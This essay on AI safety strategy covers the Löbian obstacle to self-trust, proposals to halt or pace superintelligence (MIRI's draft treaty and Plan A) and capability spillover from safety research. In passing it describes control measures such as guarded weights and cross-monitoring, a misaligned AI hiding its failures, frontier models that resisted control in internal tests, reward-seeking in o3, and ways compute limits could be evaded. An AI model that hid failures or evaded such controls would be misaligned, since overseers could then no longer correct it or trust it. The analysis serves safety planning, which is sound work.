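The second step fails because the AI accepts only what it can prove in T, so it needs T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T already proves φ. The AI would therefore need its own proof that opening valve 7 is safe, and likewise for every other action its successor might take. This defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

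To see why the theorem holds, write □X for "T proves X", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. A standard construction gives a sentence P that refers to itself, such that T proves P is equivalent to □P → φ. Then:

1. T proves P → (□P → φ), from the way P is constructed.
2. T can reason about its own proofs, so it also proves □P → (□□P → □φ).
3. T proves □P → □□P, because T can verify any proof of P.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves □P → □φ.
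5. Since T proves □φ → φ, it also proves □P → φ.
6. That statement is equivalent to P, so T proves P.
7. T can verify this proof too, so T proves □P.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves φ.

The argument works for any φ, including a false statement such as 0 = 1. A system that could prove its own reliability about every statement would therefore prove 0 = 1 and be useless.

An AI could avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system, which T may be able to prove reliable. But the successor then needs a still weaker system for its own successor. An AI that starts with 100 such levels can approve at most 100 generations, each able to prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean keeping part of its code fixed. *Löb-Safe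 Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that remain consistent.

### What the obstacle implies about real systems

The Löbian obstacle does not show that AI can't improve itself. Today's models act without proofs, and companies approve new ones on the basis of tests and judgement. A system built this way could design its successor without difficulty, but it would have no proof that the successor was safe. In 2015, MIRI already thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It studied proof-based agents because they were the best formal model available of how an agent could reason about something smarter than itself.

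Proof would also guarantee less than it seems to, because an agent's proofs about the world depend on assumptions about how likely different worlds are and how far it can trust its memory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

The obstacle may also disappear if agents can be uncertain. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to estimators that revise their conclusions when they see new arguments, so such an estimator could plausibly trust itself. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent believe its logic is sound without proving it. This works for one handover, but if the successor also relies on that belief, the first agent has to decide whether to trust a reasoner that holds it. If the belief functions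 as another axiom, the original problem returns for the logic with that axiom added.

Even a small risk at each step may be too much over a long chain of AI successors. If each step independently has a 99% chance of preserving safety, 100 steps in a row have about a 37% chance of doing so. At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 99%. People who expect an AI to rewrite itself many times therefore have reason to want something close to proof that each step preserves safety, or an argument that trust improves along the chain, as Greenblatt hopes it will after a handoff.

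Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for a theory of trust among agents that use probabilities. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Demski et al. prove that an agent which chooses its whole plan in a single calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. They call this result unsatisfying, because such an agent makes all its decisions at the start and never has to trust one it will make later.

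The next theorem that Demski and colleagues prove covers an agent that makes one decision at a time. The proof assumes that the agent never gets stuck in a plan where each choice makes sense given the others but the whole plan is poor. They admit that the agent's trust in itself then depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", and they go on to look for weaker ones. The same mathematics could eventually apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI, or to an AI deciding whether to let people change it, but they say it is a long way from yielding practical advice on any of these.

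A funder's interest in this work should depend partly on how they expect superintelligence to arise. If a single AI repeatedly rewrites itself, tiling is close to the central problem. If people train each new model from scratch and decide whether to use it, the more important question is when they can justifiably trust the model.

### Slow progress and idealized agents

The tiling problem illustrates the usual complaint that theory progresses too slowly. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and 12 years later Demski and colleagues offered what they call mathematical sketches. MIRI, which started much of this research, has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. At this pace, a usable theory is unlikely to arrive within a few years.

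The record is weaker evidence about what a larger field could do. Very few people have worked on the problem, and Abram Demski said in *Seeking collaborators* that he had no funding for his project. Serial work also needs an early start, and a larger staff could pursue several lines of thought at once. ARC's experience suggests that a more specific goal could help too. One of its researchers wrote that ARC's progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since 2022, mostly because ARC had settled on the more specific goal of beating sampling.

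A deeper objection is that idealized agents have little to do with trained networks. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, who works in the field, says he has never felt that his research needed an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he thinks current models don't display what he is trying to understand. He compares agent foundations to computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

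A critic pointed out that humans and current models both behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and argued that a theory that explains neither is unlikely to fit the first dangerous systems. Computation may also be unusually easy to describe mathematically. Another commenter answered that thinking alone had produced many of science's basic concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, and that most experiments also produce nothing useful. The critic replied that ideas like Einstein's succeeded because scientists then checked them against experiments.

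The critic has the stronger argument about checking, though Altair could still be right about where the ideas will come from. Ideas can also be tested without an experiment, by seeing whether different definitions of the same concept agree. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing defined computation in quite different ways, but their definitions covered the same functions, which was good evidence that they had found something real. Altair says his field is still working out which mathematical objects to study, so nobody can yet point to similar agreement about agents.

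Without such agreement, funders can mistake elegant mathematics for useful theory. They can ask a theorist which assumption is most likely to fail for a superintelligence, and what result would lead the theorist to drop the approach. They can also ask for a prediction about a small, buildable system that follows from the theory but could not be made from common sense alone. ARC can already meet this request by comparing its estimates with the true answers. Researchers working on natural abstractions could predict which concepts two separately trained networks will share and then look for them.

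Better definitions can improve experiments even if the larger theory is never completed. For example, the measurements of reward-seeking in o3 depended on separating what the grader rewarded from what users and developers wanted. A good definition of agency might let experimenters measure how agent-like a model is becoming during training, which is the question Altair's critic most wanted the field to answer.

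### What AI-written proofs change

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 and that OpenAI released versions for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it tried without success. If nine attempts failed for each that succeeded, each theorem would still cost only about $20,000. AI has since proved more famous results.

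AI can now also turn a theorist's high-level sketch into a rigorous proof, according to Kearns and Roth (2026) in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*. An alignment theorist who can state a conjecture exactly therefore has a good chance of settling it quickly and with little effort.

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what people meant. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about the ten results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In ordinary mathematics, experts usually agree on what a famous conjecture means, so they can check the formal statement against it. In alignment, the definition is often the hard part. If someone proves that an AI never harms people but defines harm as physical injury, the proof could be valid and the AI could still deceive people.

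How much faster proofs would speed up theoretical research depends on how theorists spend their time. If proofs take up 30% of a project and choosing definitions takes the rest, making proofs instant speeds up the project by a factor of only about 1.4. The gain could be larger, because theorists often discover that a definition is bad by proving what follows from it. A group with 20 candidate definitions might once have spent two months checking each, or more than three years in total. With AI, it could check them all within weeks and drop any that lead to absurd results, though the remaining definitions might still not describe anything that matters.

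Theorists' reports from 2026 are consistent with this. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one theorist said that a colleague tried to give work to language models about once a day. The models were best at finding known facts, and could occasionally combine a few of them to complete a technically dense proof. They had also sped up coding dramatically. For anything novel they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When asked about the newer Fable and Sol models, the group said these were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was still testing them on new theory. Stronger models have come out since, so this assessment may already be too pessimistic.

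Some theorists have gone further in using AI. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) studies agents that fail to coordinate with their future selves, and its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI. ARC has launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers, and encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like. ARC is unsure whether it will learn general lessons from entries written mostly by AI. It also warns that entrants could cheat the program that counts their computing operations, so someone will have to examine how the best entries work.

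Funders should therefore give less weight to the number of theorems a group proves, and be more willing to pay for the work that comes before a proof. A group could publish its candidate definitions, with examples each one should handle and conjectures that would expose a bad one, and then give the conjectures to AI to prove or disprove. Funders could pay a second group to look for flaws in the definitions. Programmes that can state their problems this precisely will benefit most when AI makes proofs easy to produce. ARC's programme can already do this, while much of agent foundations still needs people to work out what the theorems should be about.

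## Slowing or prohibiting the development of superintelligence

Theory about superintelligence may take decades to mature, and proving results faster shortens only part of the work. People who think superintelligence carries most of the risk, and who doubt that anyone will learn to align it in the next few years, therefore often want governments to slow or prohibit its development.

### Why some people want more time and others do not

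The earlier illustrative numbers gave a 27.9% chance of surviving both stages. Each extra percentage point of q, the chance that early AI produces sound safety research and developers use it, added 0.63 points to that chance. Suppose an international deal would raise the chance of survival to 50%. Each extra percentage point in the chance that governments make the deal would then add 0.22 points, so raising q is better if a one-point increase in either takes the same effort.

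The order reverses for someone who thinks that even sound research would leave only a 20% chance of surviving superintelligence. That person starts with an 11.7% chance of surviving both stages. Raising q by one percentage point adds only 0.09 points to that chance, while raising the probability of the deal by one point adds 0.38.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, argue that development should stop before AI can automate AI research. They think humanity could probably survive AI's other dangers, such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment, but could not recover from a misaligned superintelligence. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how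 they train new ones, and that takes more intrusive inspection. Stopping this early would also prevent early transformative AI, so someone with an early-risk view could support it too.

Others expect the worst danger to come late but still oppose a halt. Some think rival states would never agree to one, or that it would collapse and leave the world worse off. Others want more capable AI because they expect it to do much of the alignment research.

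Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he says people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. But he doesn't think this justifies racing, and he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The defence argument is also weaker if a halt covers everyone, since attackers' models would mostly stop improving too.

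### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

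The statement is short enough for people with very different worries to sign. It doesn't specify exactly what development would be prohibited, how compliance would be checked, or who would decide whether a consensus existed, all of which a treaty would have to settle.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's team published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to report their code and data and let inspectors monitor the run. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³.

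These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Under the limits, people could keep using existing models, but companies could not train more powerful general ones.

The draft would require owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in supervised facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of that size takes a week to reach 10²² operations, ten weeks to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster would therefore take a long time to break the main limit. Someone who linked many such clusters could go faster, and the draft restricts research on training across scattered chips.

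It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI. Medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would remain legal. Governments would find the chips by combining sales records, data on power use, inspections and intelligence. They would monitor research through whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

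Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, penalties start with sanctions, and as a last resort states could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A state can leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The United States and China would govern by unanimous consent, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering and its right to act alone.

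The halt is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment and governments time to prepare for problems such as concentrated power. It might last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in alignment research, a consensus on which methods work, and a single cautious, globally monitored development project. The team leaves the exact conditions open.

Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would work if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. They wanted to stop that progress before AI could do much AI research, and METR estimated that AI was already speeding up such research at Anthropic by October 2026. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to restrict what people do with existing models, and the draft agreement mostly avoids such restrictions.

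### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its alternative in July 2026. The scenario in *AI 2040* is a recommendation, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is the order of events, as hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describe it:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the world temporarily stops training new models.
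2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. They move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
3. Companies resume training, publish their algorithms and stay under a capability ceiling. Both countries raise it at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that is about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.
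5. Around 2040, if they are very confident that these AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the reasoning in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks a few months is too little time to solve alignment because a capable misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late, and developers may have to stop and restart several times. He doubts that humans alone could solve it in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could solve it in a few years.

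Until researchers can trust those AIs, Plan A relies on controlling them. The AIs stay in guarded data centres with connections too slow to copy out their weights, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Plan A therefore needs much of the research that Wentworth argued against, even though the plan's purpose is to make superintelligence safe. MIRI's team thinks early AI is unlikely to be either aligned or controllable enough for this, and calls relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

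| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Training outside audited data centres and capability above a rising ceiling |
| Treatment of research | Prohibits or supervises some topics | Requires companies to publish it |
| How states check | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Chip tracking, audits, devices that monitor data centres |
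| Use of the time | Alignment research without more powerful AI | Alignment research done mostly by expert-level AI |
| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then cyber or military action | The other side destroys the cheater's data centres |
| End | When alignment and governance are ready, perhaps after decades | About 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved |

The checks in Plan A would be cheap compared with what they protect. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Getting agreement would be much harder. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did.

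### What laboratory staff and governments were saying by December 2026

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the AI company employees who called for pacing tools in July 2026 did not ask for a pause. By September some were blunter about the risks. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

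*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

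An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.

The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models. Mills writes that the internal models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field. If the account is right, it is therefore evidence of danger before superintelligence and supports the early-risk view at least as much as the late one. Keeping the models internal would protect the public from misuse, but not from the dangers of internal use.

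OpenAI's leaders have also proposed limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. A limit based on perplexity would capture gains from better algorithms, which a limit on training operations misses. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions, so companies would need other measures too.

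A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This proposal is closer to Plan A's rising ceiling than to MIRI's prohibition.

In September the United States and China announced a dialogue that Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

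The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one specific commitment, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

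These steps resemble the first ones MIRI suggests, which are simple joint promises and secure channels between officials. MIRI's later steps include advance notice of major training runs and joint tests of verification. None of the reported commitments limits training or lets one country inspect the other's chips.

### Better algorithms could defeat limits on hardware

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. To keep people from building more capable models, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and a fifth of a chip after four. An H100 is only 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer computers, so inspectors would soon have to monitor people's homes. A single invention can also match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design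 behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

MIRI's team would restrict research for this reason. If the restrictions reduced the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, ten years of progress would cut the operations needed by a factor of 6 instead of 59,000. But research is harder to detect than a data centre. The team is reassured by how few people can do the research, though this is less reassuring now that a small group can use existing AI models to do much of the work.

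Plan A instead calls for companies to publish their methods, so that nobody gains much by hoarding a discovery, and for most progress to come from larger training runs that auditors can see. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because outsiders could learn which practices are dangerous and get companies to stop them. But a covert project could use the published methods too. Astral Codex Ten says the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

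That calculation fails if someone finds a way to build very capable AI with little computing power. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says such leaps have been rare, and that the writer would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them. Plan A might do this by the mid-2030s, because it would supply huge numbers of AIs that can do expert-level research. Auditors could stop those AIs from working on the problem in licensed data centres, but the past rate of discovery would no longer be a good guide to the future rate.

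### A deal may collapse

If a deal has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 40% chance of lasting thirty. This cumulative risk is one of Plan A's main reasons for not waiting longer. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

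A collapse of the deal could also leave the world in more danger than before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software while the world builds far more chips. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

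Plan A would deter cheating through a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. Forethought doubts that either country would detect cheating and act on it within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to act.

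If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. Each country would keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so China would fall from about half of US computing power under the deal to about a tenth. Preventing a quick recovery would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat automatically, but this would require trustworthy AI before the plan had finished producing it.

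Forethought leans instead towards stopping the building of chips and data centres, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved too risky, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that the economy depended on. But software is easier for covert projects to steal, and the resulting models might reason in ways that people cannot read.

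MIRI's draft has a milder version of the same problem because it leaves existing chips in place, so a state that broke the agreement might move quickly. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could force such a state to spend a decade or more rebuilding them. They kept the chips to preserve safe uses of AI and make the agreement more acceptable.

Two people who agree on how likely a deal is to collapse can still disagree about whether to sign it, because they disagree about how dangerous the world is without one. Suppose a lasting deal would cut the risk of catastrophe to a quarter of its default level, and a collapse would raise it to 90%. Someone who thinks the default risk is 60% should support the deal unless the chance of collapse is above 60%. Someone who thinks the default risk is 10% should oppose it if the chance of collapse is above about 9%.

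### Who would hold power

Tracking chips, inspecting laboratories and questioning researchers would give governments new powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and controls shared between countries. These safeguards would be weakest in countries whose governments already face few checks.

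Plan A spreads power more deliberately, by making research public and letting other companies and countries catch up. This creates a bargaining problem. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that access and time, the terms that would attract China, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Forethought worries that China would be better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed, but thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of China winning.

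One critic of *AI 2040* says its deal is incomplete because it explains how the two countries would watch and threaten each other but includes no procedures for making joint decisions. The plan depends on the countries deciding correctly when to raise the ceiling. MIRI's draft has more formal procedures, but disagreement between its two leading members could still prevent decisions.

### The cost of delay, and the chance that the premise is wrong

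Slowing AI development delays cures and slows economic growth. About 60 million people die each year. If an aligned superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in up to 300 million additional deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by four percentage points would save 320 million of the people alive today, in expectation. Counting only these lives, a ten-year delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by about four points or more.

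Delaying superintelligence would sacrifice fewer benefits under Plan A, because expert-level AI would provide many of them in the meantime. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and Astral Codex Ten imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. MIRI's draft would sacrifice far more, because it preserves current models and narrow applications but rules out the general expert-level AI that Plan A would use for medicine and science.

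Superintelligence may also be impossible with anything like current methods, or much further away than these plans assume. A halt would then sacrifice useful technology to prevent something that was not going to happen. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten would feel better about the plan if more thought had gone into a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls. The blog's author accepts that he is wrong about everything if AI is heading for only modest innovations in the 2040s.

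If AI never gets near a capability ceiling, the ceiling restricts nobody, although companies would still have to move their chips and publish their research. MIRI's draft limits training operations whether or not larger models would be dangerous, so it has greater downsides if its premise is wrong. The coalition could raise the limits as it learned more, but a halt on large training runs would prevent the experiments most likely to show that progress had stalled. Another commenter replied that even without superintelligence, competition could concentrate power or gradually push people aside, which would leave some reason to slow down.

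### What a halt would do to other safety research

MIRI's draft would allow many small experiments without monitoring. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore train on about 17 billion tokens before reaching the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model by training it on a few thousand invented documents need only a few million tokens.

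Research on how motives develop during long reinforcement learning would be set back more, since the most informative runs could exceed the limit on post-training. Researchers also could not check whether a finding holds for the next generation of general models, because companies would not be training one. The draft lets the coalition's technical body authorize runs for narrow safety purposes, but officials would have to decide which ones qualify. That can be hard if, as Pachocki says, concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It was essential to early AI assistants, so officials might well have classed it as prohibited capabilities research.

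A halt would also change which work is most valuable. Theoretical work would become more valuable because researchers would have time for steps that must be done in sequence. Findings about today's models would stay relevant for longer, while plans to automate alignment research would have to rely on existing AI. Under Plan A, by contrast, control and automated alignment research would become central. Plan A estimates an 80 to 95% chance that nothing like it happens, so money spent only on preparing for a deal would help little in most futures. Greenblatt therefore has separate plans for different levels of political will.

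Both designs need ways to track chips and to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building devices for this now. Alignment researchers could also prepare by listing the experiments a treaty should permit, the computing power each one needs, and the results outsiders should see. Negotiators in a crisis would have little time to write such a list, and a hastily drafted ban could stop much of the research it was meant to provide time for.

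## Weighing the capability gains that safety research causes

Officials who try to ban capabilities research would find that some of it is also safety research. Funders face the same overlap without a ban. Capability spillover is an increase in AI capability, or in the speed of AI progress, that safety research causes. It uses up lead time, which is the time available for safety work before the next, more dangerous stage of capability. There are four main routes:

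- Methods that make models more useful. A model that does what people ask is safer in some ways and easier to sell, and the income pays for larger models.
- Insight into how models work. According to *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, models that people don't understand are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. An explanation that makes a model less risky may therefore also help people improve it.
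- Tools for automated research. An agent that can run alignment experiments can usually run capabilities experiments too.
- Commercial confidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, which makes it hard to use opaque models for them. Better explanations could open those markets.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a step towards methods such as debate. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

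In 2023 Christiano defended the work on human feedback, arguing that researchers learn more about the flaws of a basic method by building it than by speculating about it, and that harder methods use many of the same parts. He expected spillover from safety research to be a small share of total AI progress, because few people do this research and they are not trying to speed up AI. He thought companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up faster, cancelling much of the delay. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI nearer by a few days.

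Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the harm was much greater. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to training on human feedback. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface, the free access and people's surprise at how good the underlying models had become. He had seen only modest differences between a model trained on human feedback and a similar one trained on good examples.

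Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, so he meant an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. But Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks.

Habryka later cited the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that companies could not make a good product without human feedback. The evidence is weak because outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and one commenter blamed poor training data.

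Christiano's more damaging concession was that the early start on debate and similar methods was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected these methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need, so researchers could have worked on something else until larger models arrived.

### A break-even rule

Let g be the number of percentage points a project adds to the chance of survival, ignoring spillover. Let d be the number of months by which it brings superintelligence nearer, and v the value of one month of lead time, also in percentage points. The project pays off if

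g > d × v

For example, a project with g = 0.5 breaks even at five months lost if v = 0.1, but at 1.25 months lost if v = 0.4.

If human feedback was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, the estimates by Christiano and Habryka imply that it shortened AI timelines by between half a week and eight weeks. To offset this, the research needed to raise the chance of survival by between about 0.01 points (half a week, v = 0.1) and about 0.7 points (eight weeks, v = 0.4).

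Nobody has measured v, but some published estimates give a rough idea of it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. The difference averages about 0.57 percentage points a month over the ten years. But the first plan also has far more political will behind it. If time accounts for half the difference, v averages about 0.28 points a month. The first few months are probably worth more than the last few.

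The log-odds rule shows how v depends on where someone thinks the risk lies. If a month of lead time adds m to the log-odds of surviving superintelligence, it adds s₁ × s₂ × r₂ × m to the overall chance of survival. The table uses a 10% risk from early systems and m = 0.02. It compares a project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of surviving the early stage with one that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of surviving superintelligence.

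| Risk from superintelligence | v, in points | Most months the early-stage project can cost | Most months the superintelligence project can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 5 |

Someone who expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence usually has a larger v, because more of the risk lies in the period that an extra month would help people prepare for. The exception is an extreme pessimist, who thinks a month is very unlikely to make the difference between survival and catastrophe. Any project also adds fewer points for the pessimist, so a smaller v doesn't make them more tolerant of spillover. Pessimism about superintelligence makes spillover from control research much harder to justify, but it doesn't change the limit for research on superintelligence itself.

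The value of m may also be much larger than 0.02 for someone who thinks alignment needs decades of serial theoretical work, or that governments are close to a treaty, and it should be close to zero for someone who thinks people would not use the extra time well. A person with an early-risk view can also have a large v, for instance if control methods are a few months from being ready and dangerous systems are about to arrive.

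When safety research speeds up AI capabilities, the harm depends on which period it shortens. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that a later date is often only a proxy for getting developments in a better order. An extra month is valuable if people use it to finish important safety work that would otherwise have come too late. A project that brings both early transformative AI and superintelligence forward by a month takes away a month of preparation with today's tools, while one that brings only superintelligence forward takes away a month in which AI could have done much more of the work. The roadmap for *AI 2040* implies that the later month is worth more. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that developers should probably accept some extra risk of losing control earlier on in exchange for more time to make the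 handoff safe.

### Soares's warning about interpretability

In April 2023, Nate Soares applied similar reasoning to interpretability, a field he supports, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guessed that the field was not yet close to producing large capability gains, and that openness was helping it grow. But he expected that if it became successful enough to help prevent a catastrophe, researchers would discover serious capability improvements first. He wanted them to start working privately before then, and to share results within a network of people at different organizations who had promised not to use them to advance the frontier. He thought keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important.

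The evidence for spillover was thin at the time. One commenter knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. The commenter also relayed a reason to expect more spillover, which is that researchers may look to interpretability for ideas as models become too expensive to try many designs. Another commenter saw no record of interpretability leading to improvements of any kind, which is reassuring about d but equally a problem for g.

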